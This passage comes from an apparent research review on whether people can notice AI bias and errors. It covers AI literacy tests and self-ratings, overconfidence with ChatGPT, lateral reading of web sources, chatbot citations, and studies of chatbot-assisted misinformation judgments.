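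Kuhl and Bush found that participants who had received recommendations without explanations later leaned toward the gender the AI had favored, while those who had also received explanations leaned the other way. An explanation might say, for example, that a candidate would have won with a better education score. This analysis covered only the 130 participants who had judged equally qualified pairs both before and after using the AI. If the reversal is real, the explanations replaced one bias with another, and an assessor who checked only whether people had stopped copying the AI would mistake that for success.

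### Reporting, and what training adds

None of these experiments measured how many people would report a biased tool if given a way to do so. The nearest evidence comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the European experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues report that these volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but their responses suggest that some people who recognize bias would not report it unless their employer had made reporting part of the job.

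The evidence on training is also limited. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterward. In this five-minute test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate which ideas they associate with each other. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training. Taking the test first appeared to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13 percentage points. For example, people chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

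This result is only a trend. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The shift also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended. When the AI favored Black candidates for well-paid jobs, a further shift toward them meant following its bias more closely. The test may have changed whom people preferred without making them better at recognizing a biased tool.

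According to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems*, a tool that coaches people as they write prompts for AI images increased their awareness of bias and their confidence in writing prompts to reduce it, though they also found it frustrating. These gains don't show that people could pick out the biased images from a mixed set.

Training people to notice bias may be worthwhile. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which AI recommendations favored German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on the AI less once they noticed its bias. But people who notice bias may already be more skeptical, and the European professionals followed a tool they knew was biased.

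None of these studies linked hours of training to noticing, resisting or reporting bias. They therefore give no basis for estimating how much, if at all, New Jersey's two compulsory credit hours on diversity, inclusion and the elimination of bias improve any of the three. A trial of shorter and longer courses, like the one proposed in the previous section, could test this by giving each recruiter 20 shortlists from either a biased tool or a fair one. The researchers would compare the recruiters' choices with those of colleagues working without AI, provide a button for reporting problems to the tool's owner, and ask at the end whether the tool had favored anyone. Reports of bias in the fair tool would count as false alarms.

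## Self-ratings compared with tests of AI literacy

Researchers more often measure AI literacy with self-rating questionnaires than by planting errors in AI answers and recording who catches them, because planting errors takes a lot of work. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) identified 16 scales that researchers had tried to validate, the oldest from 2021, and 13 of them used self-report.

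In one self-rating scale, people rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The sample statements in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, a study that used the scale, include "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" and "I always comply with ethical principles when using AI applications or products." Few people would admit to ignoring ethical principles, and anyone who strongly agrees with all 12 gets the highest possible score without using an AI system.

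The remaining three scales are performance-based tests. University students answer 30 multiple-choice questions and do a sorting exercise, middle-school students answer 20 multiple-choice questions, and members of the general public judge 56 statements true or false. All three test what people know about AI without having them use an AI system.

Researchers who want to avoid self-ratings have since gained more tests to choose from. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for schoolteachers and describes another, AICOS, which its developers tried on 514 people. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) covers systems that produce text, images and other content. However, GLAT and the teachers' test still consist of multiple-choice questions.

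### How researchers build a test and check it

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) built GLAT from a list of 25 concepts they drew from 19 documents, including journal articles and educational material from AI companies. They wrote a multiple-choice question for each concept, basing the wrong answers on common misconceptions. Specialists in AI, educational psychology and testing reviewed the draft questions, and about 200 students then tried them.

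| Area | What the question asks | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What a "token" is in a language model (a unit of text, such as a word or part of one) | 57% |
| Use | What to do about a customer service chatbot that gives outdated information | 73% |
| Evaluation | What to do next with an AI summary of a research paper | 72% |
| Ethics | What could make hiring unfair when AI screens job applications | 69% |

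The students also rated the test's relevance at 4.6 out of 5. Jin and colleagues count this as evidence that the test covers the right content, but students who know little about AI are poorly qualified to judge what a test of AI literacy should include.

A question is useful only if people who do well on the whole test get it right more often than people who do badly. Jin and colleagues dropped five questions that did not meet this standard, leaving 20. Finney, Mehou and colleagues gave all 25 to 6,746 new students at two American universities for *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students* (2026), and two of the five dropped questions worked well. Jin and colleagues' sample of 200 was evidently too small to reliably tell good questions from bad.

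#### Reliability

Researchers usually report a test's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions tend to do well on the others. A value of 1 means perfect consistency. GLAT's alpha was 0.80 among 355 students in its main validation study and 0.77 among Finney and colleagues' students, who got an average of 59% of the 20 questions right.

Test developers usually treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable, but even 0.77 leaves a wide margin of error for one person's score. The students' scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points, which gives each score a 95% margin of nearly plus or minus 4 points. A student who got 12 out of 20 might have a true score anywhere from about 8 to 16. Finney and colleagues sensibly used the test to find out whether new students in general needed AI education. An employer who refused someone access to AI tools for scoring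 11 instead of 13 would be basing the decision mostly on chance.

#### Factor structure

Factor analysis shows which answers tend to go together. If evaluating AI output were a distinct ability, people's answers to the evaluation questions would correlate more with each other than with their other answers. Jin and colleagues found that a single underlying ability explained the answers to GLAT well, so its developers recommend using only the total score. Four of the 20 questions are about evaluating output or creating content with AI. A person who missed only those four would score 16, well above the average student.

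#### Item response theory

Counting right answers treats every question alike. Item response theory instead estimates how the chance of a right answer to each question rises with a person's ability. The version that Jin and colleagues chose for GLAT uses this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a right answer. θ is the person's ability, in standard deviations above or below the average. b is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a is how steeply the chance rises around that point.

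On an imaginary question with a difficulty of −0.8 and a steepness of 1.5, someone one standard deviation below average has a 43% chance of answering correctly, and an average person has a 77% chance. For people one and two standard deviations above average, the chances are 94% and 99%. The question can therefore separate weak test-takers from average ones but can hardly separate good ones from excellent ones.

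GLAT as a whole has the same limitation, since it is most precise for people about 0.8 standard deviations below average. It can help a university find beginners who need teaching, but it is much less suitable for choosing someone to check everyone else's AI output.

#### What these checks leave out

A self-report scale can pass all these statistical checks without measuring ability. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy, Critical Thinking Disposition, and Clinical Competence Among Nursing Students* describes a 19-item scale whose developer, Kang, reviewed the literature, interviewed AI experts, had eight experts assess the content, ran a pilot with 42 students and analyzed the answers of 400 people. The alpha was 0.91, higher than GLAT's. None of these steps compared students' self-ratings with their performance. People who rate themselves generously on one statement tend to do so on the next,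 and that consistency raises alpha.

Lintner found that most AI literacy scales had good evidence of internal consistency and factor structure, but few had evidence of responsiveness, which means that scores change when people's ability changes. Anyone who uses a scale before and after a course needs that evidence most. No scale had been tested to see whether it worked the same way in different cultures.

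### Whether scores predict work with a chatbot

The best evidence that a test measures something useful is that its scores predict what people do outside the test. Jin and colleagues recruited 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and other health subjects. The students took GLAT and a chart-reading test, and rated their own skill with ChatGPT. They then studied charts of how two nurses had worked together in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about the charts and answered six multiple-choice questions. Finally, they repeated the task with new data and a chatbot's help.

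The table shows how strongly each measure predicted students' scores on the task with the chatbot, with the other measures held constant. A value of 0.22 means that students one standard deviation higher on the measure scored, on average, 0.22 standard deviations higher on the task. The intervals were calculated from the study's published test statistics.

| Measure | Predicted difference in score with the chatbot | 95% interval |
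|---|---|---|
| Chart-reading test | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
| GLAT | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Same task without the chatbot | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.31 |
| Self-rated skill with ChatGPT | −0.16 | −0.36 to 0.04 |

GLAT scores predicted students' performance better than self-ratings, which if anything were negatively related to it. But the interval for GLAT only just excludes zero, and the ability to read charts was at least as strong a predictor. Students who concentrate harder on one multiple-choice test may also concentrate harder on the next, which could explain some of the link between GLAT scores and performance.

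The task is the larger problem if the question is who catches bad output. Jin and colleagues built the chatbot to draw on stored information about the charts to reduce hallucinations, and they planted no errors. Their result suggests that people with higher GLAT scores get somewhat more out of a fairly dependable chatbot, but they did not test whether those people notice when a chatbot is wrong. A study that gave 200 people GLAT and then asked them to judge a set of sound and faulty answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2 between GLAT scores and d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of answer apart.

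Other researchers have adopted GLAT anyway. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), for example, used it instead of a self-report scale because it tests knowledge and judgment. That is a good reason to prefer it, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof that the test-taker can detect errors.

Test conditions matter too. The students in Finney and colleagues' study took GLAT at home, unsupervised, knowing that their scores would not affect their grades. They could have asked a chatbot for the answers, or not tried. The 61 students who said they always relied on AI for academic work averaged 6.9 out of 20, when guessing would give about 5. The heaviest users may know very little about AI, or some students may have clicked through the whole survey without reading it.

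### Matched ratings and questions for teachers

A self-report scale and a test may disagree because they cover different things. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by developing both from the same framework, with statements and questions about understanding, using and evaluating AI, and about AI ethics. They analyzed the answers of 288 practicing and trainee teachers in Taiwan.

One statement about use was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." A corresponding test question asked teachers which of four classroom tasks, all about a video game, called for a high temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied a chatbot's answers are. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for a character, because the other three tasks needed accurate information.

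The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.24, self-ratings accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Random error in the two measures weakens any correlation, but correcting for it would raise the highest figure only to about 0.3. Teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI were among the weakest predictors, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.17.

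The teachers may have judged their own skills correctly. Someone can use a chatbot every day to write letters to parents, and do it well, without having heard of the temperature setting. The self-rating statements matched the test questions more closely than in most studies, but still only loosely. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize GLAT because some of its questions require technical vocabulary that most teachers have no reason to know.

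The researchers also sorted the teachers into six groups. One group of 43 combined high self-ratings with lower test scores, and another of 59 combined low self-ratings with scores near the average. "High" and "low" are relative to the other teachers, because a rating of 4 out of 5 can't be converted into an expected number of right answers. The first group rated themselves higher than the other teachers rated themselves, but didn't score higher on the test.

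Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether AI training makes people better judges of their own ability. In their results, only teachers who had already had some AI literacy education overestimated their ability, but in their discussion, they describe overestimation as milder in that group than among teachers without any. They also did not assign anyone to training, so their study could not have shown whether training has this effect.

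### Self-rated literacy and overconfidence

Researchers can test whether people misjudge their own ability in absolute terms by having them estimate their score on a test they have just taken. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, using 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their first study, 246 people solved the problems with ChatGPT and had to prompt it at least once per problem. In the second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

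| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised scores considerably, and people using it overestimated their results by nearly 4 points, but people without AI overestimated theirs by just as much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a novice can now use AI to produce work that looks like an expert's, so the quality of the work is no longer a good guide to the ability of the person who submitted it. That may well be true of essays, but it doesn't explain an overestimate that was just as large without AI.

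People sometimes underestimate their performance too. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final six-question test, and their average prediction was too low in every experimental condition. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, so a uniform correction, such as subtracting a fifth from every estimate, would not work.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores by more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put it strongly in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." If that were true, AI courses might do harm by making people more confident without improving their performance.

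The quoted claim is much stronger than the evidence for it. The correlation between AI literacy and overestimation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. More importantly, people rated their own AI literacy, on a 31-item scale, after doing the problems. Someone who estimates their score generously would probably rate their technical understanding generously too. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They could test the claim properly by replacing the self-ratings with a knowledge test, and could randomly assign people to a course to find out whether training causes overconfidence.

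ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.65 out of 20, so it got nearly a third of the problems wrong, and nobody had planted those mistakes. People who used it did slightly worse than it did alone, so they must have missed many of its errors or introduced about as many as they fixed. People's self-ratings on critical appraisal, the ability to question AI and its results, had almost no correlation with their scores (0.06 and 0.08 in the two studies). Everyone had the same chatbot, so scores were bunched together, which makes any correlation harder to find. Even so, an employer who used these ratings to choose people to check ChatGPT's reasoning would have done little better than choosing at random.

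### Knowledge questions, scenarios and live tasks

Researchers call a test "objective" or "performance-based" if it has right answers. These terms cover three quite different activities, which roughly match the first three levels of Miller's pyramid: answering knowledge questions ("knows"), judging scenarios ("knows how") and doing live tasks with real or simulated AI output ("shows how").

Imagine that Carla, a policy analyst, takes one test of each type. She correctly answers that language models can invent findings. For the scenario, she gets GLAT's question about an AI summary of a study on screen time and children's attention. She can accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare the summary with the original paper, or have another AI tool write a second summary. She sensibly chooses to compare it with the original paper.

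For the live task, an examiner gives Carla five AI summaries, the five papers they summarize, and 40 minutes. One summary states that screen time was linked to shorter attention spans in children aged 8 to 12. Carla reads the abstract, which mentions that age range, and approves the summary. A table on the ninth page of the paper shows that the link held only for those aged 11 and 12. Another summary gives a figure that does not appear in its paper, but Carla has four minutes left when she reaches it and approves it unread.

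| Type of test | What Carla does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question | States that language models can invent findings | Correct |
| Scenario judgment | Chooses to compare the summary with the paper | Correct |
| Live task | Reviews five summaries, two of them faulty | Misses both faults |

She answered the first two tests honestly and correctly. She failed the live task because checking a summary takes time and skill in reading papers, which the first two tests didn't require.

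Training can raise scores on knowledge questions. In two Hong Kong studies described by Finney and colleagues, students took a seven-hour course on AI concepts, and their average score on a 14-question test rose from about 45% to 61%. An administrator could fairly report that the students had learned something, but Carla's case shows why the higher scores wouldn't establish that the students could catch a false statement.

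Scenario questions are closer to real use of AI, but which answer counts as correct can depend on the question writers' opinions. In GLAT's question about the customer service chatbot with outdated information, a competent manager might do all four of the things offered as choices: let users flag errors, update the chatbot's data regularly, pass difficult queries to staff, and audit its performance.

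Facts about AI also go out of date. Another GLAT question is whether a language model is unlikely to give an accurate summary of the latest financial trends in real time. Jin and colleagues wrote it to test whether students know that a model's training data ends at a certain date. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a well-informed student might reasonably give the answer that counts as wrong.

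Live tasks avoid some of these problems but take longer. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, people spent an average of 42 minutes on the 20 logic problems with ChatGPT, and the researchers got only one score per person. The self-report scale they used takes about six to eight minutes, according to the studies in Lintner's review.

### PISA 2029 and records of real conversations

The largest planned test of this kind is part of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PISA will add media and AI literacy in 2029. Students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. The assessment should therefore be closer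 to a live task than GLAT is.

The test is still in development. The OECD published a first draft of the framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini et al., 2026), as Media and Learning reported in February 2026. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will lead the work in more than 90 countries and economies.

In a simulation, the designers can choose which AI answers are faulty and show every student the same ones. The results will measure students' ability to catch errors better if the scoring also penalizes marking correct answers as faulty.

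Records of people's conversations with AI systems could show what they do when nobody is examining them. The nearest example here is the logic experiment, in which Fernandes and colleagues logged 11,944 prompts. They removed the prompts that largely copied the problem, which left 3,074. About three-quarters of the prompts were therefore little more than the pasted question, and few people would describe their own AI use that way on a questionnaire.

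Such logs are hard to turn into a score. Someone who pastes in a question may then work through the answer on paper or look it up elsewhere, and neither would appear in the log. Pasting was also a reasonable strategy in this experiment, because ChatGPT alone did slightly better than the average participant. Everyday conversations are even harder to score because nobody knows which answers were wrong. An analyst would need the user's permission to read the conversations, and would have to check every answer before counting how many errors the user had caught.

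### Where self-ratings are useful

Self-report scales are cheap to administer, need no secret answer key and cover things that a test can't, such as whether a hospital's nurses feel able to overrule an AI system or what they would like a course to cover. The nurses' answers would be useful even if they misjudged their own skill, since a nurse who doubts herself may defer to a system that she could have corrected.

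Self-ratings become a problem when an organization treats them as evidence of competence. A lawyer who needed a high self-rating to keep a license would give one. Even without such pressure, a course can change people's standards as well as their skills. Someone who has just learned how convincing invented citations can be may rate herself lower than before, although she is now better at finding them.

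Self-ratings can be misleading, as the French workshop described earlier shows. Students who attended asked the chatbot more follow-up questions, but their self-ratings barely changed, and Clerc and colleagues found that self-ratings predicted neither their behavior nor their results on the task. A school that had evaluated the workshop with a self-report scale would probably have concluded that it had no effect. Researchers have found the same problem with students' views of their search skills and doctors' views of their own competence.

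Self-ratings become more informative when people rate a particular answer and someone then checks it. In the logic experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem. Their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A detection task could collect the same ratings with one extra click per answer. An employer could then see which staff are sure of the faulty answers they accept.

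## Performance tests of information literacy

Librarians teach information literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information. The easiest way to measure it was to ask people how good they were at it, but librarians had trouble with these self-ratings long before chatbots existed. *Do People Overestimate Their Information Literacy Skills?* (Mahmood, 2016) reviewed 53 studies that compared self-ratings with test results. The two did not match, and in most cases low performers overestimated their skills.

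Gross and Latham found the same pattern when students at two schools took the Information Literacy Test, a multiple-choice exam. Students who scored below the proficient level ranked themselves far too high against their peers, and most finished the test without realizing they had done badly. Proficient students were better at correcting their estimates after the test.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If everyone guessed 70 out of 100, people who scored 50 would overestimate by 20 points and people who scored 90 would underestimate by 20. Weak searchers may therefore be no worse than others at judging their own skill, but the finding still shows that a college can't identify the students who need help by asking them.

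Researchers also did little to check the questionnaires. A later review, *Reliability and validity of self-efficacy scales assessing students’ information literacy skills* (Mahmood, 2017), found 22 self-rating scales. The usual evidence for them was internal consistency and experts' opinions of the questions, much as with AI literacy scales.

### Multiple-choice tests and simulations

Multiple-choice tests replaced students' ratings of their own skills with questions that have correct answers. Kent State University developed a well-known example, the Standardized Assessment of Information Literacy Skills (SAILS). A computer can score thousands of these tests at almost no cost, so a college can compare one year's students with the next year's. But a student who can pick the best search from a list of four may not think of it when facing an empty search box.

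Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, tried to close that gap with a simulation called iSkills. In a sample task from *Information Literacy in Digital Environments*, the student plays an employee of a fictitious company, Restoration Demolition, whose customer wants stained glass panels in good condition. The student chooses a database, narrows the search and selects the items that fit the request. The task captures a sequence of decisions that a multiple-choice question would reveal. Katz's *Testing Information Literacy in Digital Environments* describes how librarians took part from the earliest design work through the field trials.

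The exam took 60 to 75 minutes, and ETS discontinued it on June 30, 2018, according to Project CORA, a collection of teaching materials for librarians. The listing gives no reason, but cost is a plausible one, because designers had to build every simulated database and rebuild it when real search tools changed, while a multiple-choice question needs only a new sentence. Students could also find only what the designers had put in the simulation, so the exam could not test how they would cope with the open internet.

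### Judging real pages

Researchers at Stanford University used real web pages and posts to measure civic online reasoning, the ability to judge the credibility of online information about public issues. For the Stanford History Education Group's *Evaluating Information* (2016), they collected 7,804 responses from students in 12 states. They also had some students think aloud as they worked, to check that the tasks measured reasoning about sources rather than reading level or test-taking skill.

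One task for high school students shows a July 2015 post from Imgur, a website where anyone can upload pictures. The post, titled "Fukushima Nuclear Flowers," contains a photograph of misshapen daisies, and the user who posted it wrote that this is what happens when flowers get nuclear birth defects. After a reminder of the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, students write a short answer saying whether the post provides strong evidence about conditions near the plant, and why. A rater places each answer at one of three levels.

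| Level | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Accepts the post as strong evidence, or gives incorrect or incoherent reasons | The photograph shows what the radiation did |
| Emerging | Rejects the post, but without questioning where it or the photograph came from | It shows only flowers, not other plants or animals |
| Mastery | Rejects the post and questions the source of the post or the photograph | Nobody knows who posted it or whether the flowers grew near the plant |

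Of the 170 students who took the final version, fewer than 20% reached Mastery. Nearly 40% thought the post was strong evidence, and a quarter rejected it only because it left out other plants and animals.

The written explanation is the most useful part of this task. A yes-or-no question would have counted that last quarter of students as correct, although they apparently believed the photograph was what it was said to be. But the task also rewards students who distrust everything. "We don't know who posted this" is the right answer here, but it would be a poor response to a table from the national statistics office.

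#### The national study

The same group then gave six tasks and a live internet connection to 3,446 students whose backgrounds matched those of American high school students as a whole (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Students’ Civic Online Reasoning*). In the hardest task, students had to judge a website about climate science, and 96% never found out that its backers had ties to the fossil fuel industry. News Literacy Project's *Study* reports that fewer than 2% of the answers reached Mastery. Two-thirds of students could not tell news stories from advertisements on the home page of Slate, an online magazine. An earlier report on the project (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states that 90% of students received no credit on four of the six tasks.

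The study's most quoted result, that only three students traced an anonymous Facebook video to its real origin in Russia, is also its least fair. The video supposedly showed fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and students were asked whether it was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. A student could rightly have answered no because the video was anonymous, without tracing it. The share who answered yes, 52%, is the better measure of failure, and it is still high.

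### What fact checkers do differently

The climate website was hard to judge because nothing on it revealed who paid for it, and students had to leave the site to find out. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched experts at work and, in *Lateral Reading*, gave this habit its name. A person reading laterally who lands on an unfamiliar site opens new browser tabs to see what other sources say about it before spending time on the site itself. Reading vertically means staying on the page and judging it by its contents and appearance.

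Wineburg and McGrew recorded the screens of 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates while they thought aloud. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which presented itself as the project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

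| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score for judging the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score for judging minimumwage.com before a hint, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm, including after a hint | 100% | 60% | 40% |

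One fact checker spent six seconds on the wage article before opening its "About" page. She then searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results, and found a reporter's account of visiting its address and seeing no sign of an office. This took her about two minutes. Most historians read the pages carefully and learned little about who had written them. Seven of the ten historians took the reference list under the College's article as a sign of quality. Among the students, 60% rated the College's site above the Academy's.

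Some historians tried to read laterally but failed because they searched badly. One typed the wage site's name without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate.

The scoring suited the fact checkers. On the wage task, participants earned points for discovering the sponsor, which fact checkers do for a living, but none for a sound analysis of the article's argument. The American College of Pediatricians' *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023) makes the related point that fact checkers often left to look up the College before reading its whole statement on bullying. An organization's reputation is only indirect evidence about any one claim, and a lobbyist can be right about the minimum wage. Still, most readers can't evaluate research on wages themselves, so knowing that the restaurant industry paid for the page is a good start.

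### Teaching lateral reading

Comparing experts with students can't show whether students would improve by copying the experts. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested this in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, using a required government course at all six high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska. *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that about half of the roughly 500 students had six 50-minute lessons on judging online sources, from teachers the researchers had trained. The other half followed the usual curriculum.

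In one lesson, the teacher opened the Against Malaria Foundation's website and judged it vertically, looking only at the site itself. Its plain design, .com address and prominent requests for money might all look suspicious. Groups of students then looked the charity up elsewhere and found that independent reviewers rated it highly. The lesson then turned to a tweet by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and a search showed that regulators had warned him about false medical claims. The two examples taught students to tell good sources from doubtful ones when appearances were misleading.

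Students completed seven tasks before the lessons and seven matching ones afterward, including the Fukushima photograph. Some tasks gave credit for trusting a reliable source, such as a well-maintained Wikipedia page. Raters agreed almost perfectly on the scores. Students who took the lessons had about doubled their scores by the end of the semester but still earned only half of the possible points.

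Andrews calls the study a randomized experiment, but the published abstract describes a matched control group, which is weaker evidence. The result comes from five hours of teaching with much practice, and the researchers did not compare this with two hours or ten. A program in Canada had a similar result. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 students in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, but only 316 were in classes that had a control group with the same teacher.

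Some students learn to read laterally, leaving a website to check it against other sources, without learning how to judge what they find. *Measuring what matters* examined 109 students' answers about a climate website before and after five hour-long lessons from one biology teacher. The share who tried to read laterally rose from 7% to 61%. There was no control group, but an ordinary year of biology is unlikely to have produced such a large increase in such a specific skill. Some of the 61% found out that Exxon Mobil had funded the site but still got the answer wrong, because they took a large company's backing as a sign of credibility.

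#### A cheaper version of the same task

Written answers take time to rate, so the same researchers turned some tasks into multiple-choice questions, using the most common mistakes from earlier written answers as the wrong options. In one question, students chose between a Wikipedia article with a long list of references and a weak page with a university address, and picked the best reasoning from four choices. Before the lessons, 6% were right. Random guessing would have produced 25%, so the wrong options were attracting students who held those misconceptions. After the lessons, 59% were right.

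The question is quick to score and shows what students believe about Wikipedia and university addresses, but not whether they would look anything up. A state that wanted to track thousands of students could give all of them questions like this and collect written answers from a sample.

### When the page is a chatbot's answer

Lateral reading works on websites because knowing who runs a site helps a reader judge everything on it. Someone who looks up a chatbot such as ChatGPT will learn that OpenAI makes it and that it sometimes gets facts wrong, but this doesn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones, so they have to research the claim instead of the source.

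The Stanford rubric would fail here for the same reason. "We don't know where this came from" is true of any chatbot answer without sources, so a person could reach Mastery on every item without checking any of the answers. A rubric for AI output should reserve the top level for people who find independent evidence about the specific claim.

Many chatbots now cite web pages, but people seldom open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, as those systems stood in July 2025. They did not tell the students to look at the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%, yet students were still highly satisfied with most of the systems.

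Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, and the researchers recorded only hovers and clicks on the references. A low click rate may also reflect less carelessness than it suggests. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the rate is the share of references clicked, students opened about one per answer, which is enough if they chose the right one.

References can do harm if people count them without reading them. According to earlier research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), showing sources beside AI answers made people more confident and seemed to make the answers more credible, yet people often did not follow the links. The historians made the same mistake with the College's reference list. Even readers who follow the links might find more AI-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment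 to four AI search engines and used a detection tool to examine the pages they cited, some of which appeared to be AI-generated.

#### Deciding to check and checking well

People sometimes intend to verify information but don't. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants kept diaries of their searches with ChatGPT or Google, and a few entries mentioned an intention to verify something but described no checking. Whether people evaluate sources may also depend on the form of the answer. Participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) considered the origin and date of pages they found through web search, but the study reports that none asked the chatbot for its sources.

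In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people's chatbot literacy did not predict whether they checked a chatbot's answer, but people with more of it were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The study suggests that literacy affects how well people weigh the evidence they find, rather than how often they look for it. Some participants checked answers with another AI system, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

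If that result holds up, people who don't check need a different remedy from people who check badly. Someone who misses errors in ordinary work but finds them when told to check already knows how to check. She needs more time or a rule that makes checking part of the job, and a course on evaluating sources wouldn't help her.

### Letting AI do the checking

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) examines how asking a chatbot whether something is true affects people's own judgment. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the work at a conference in April 2026. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot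 that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy while using the chatbot | 21 points on average |
| Change in accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 15.3 points |
| Change in accuracy at the start of the session, before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | Down 6.8 points, not statistically significant |

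The chatbot helped people judge news while they were using it, but four weeks of conversations did not make them better at judging news without it. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with 80 people. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with a chatbot and fell back to 60% on new items without one.

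It is much less certain that using the chatbot made people worse. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point drop as a comparison with performance before the study, but participants had already used the chatbot before the week 0 measurement. Accuracy at the start of each session is a fairer test of lasting skill, and the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. By the third session, people may have been tired or bored after discussing four items at length, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause.

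The fall came almost entirely from fake items, which people increasingly accepted as real. That would fit a loss of vigilance, and participants had good reason to be less vigilant. Before the study began, the researchers removed the six news items that the chatbot had misjudged, so participants spent a month getting its advice only on items it had judged correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have caught its errors.

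The participants' self-assessments were no more reliable than those of the students in Mahmood's review. Based on written comments, the researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as initial skeptics who came to believe that the AI was teaching them to spot false information, but accuracy across the whole group had not improved.

Rani and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ask guiding questions instead of supplying answers. Such questions correlated with better detection of fake items afterward, but only weakly (0.29), and the researchers examined up to 21 conversational strategies, enough for one to pass the usual statistical threshold by chance. Guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the chatbot's help (0.46). People who were already good at spotting fakes may have drawn more questions from the chatbot, in which case the questions reflected their skill rather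 than causing it.

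## Randomized trials of continuing medical education

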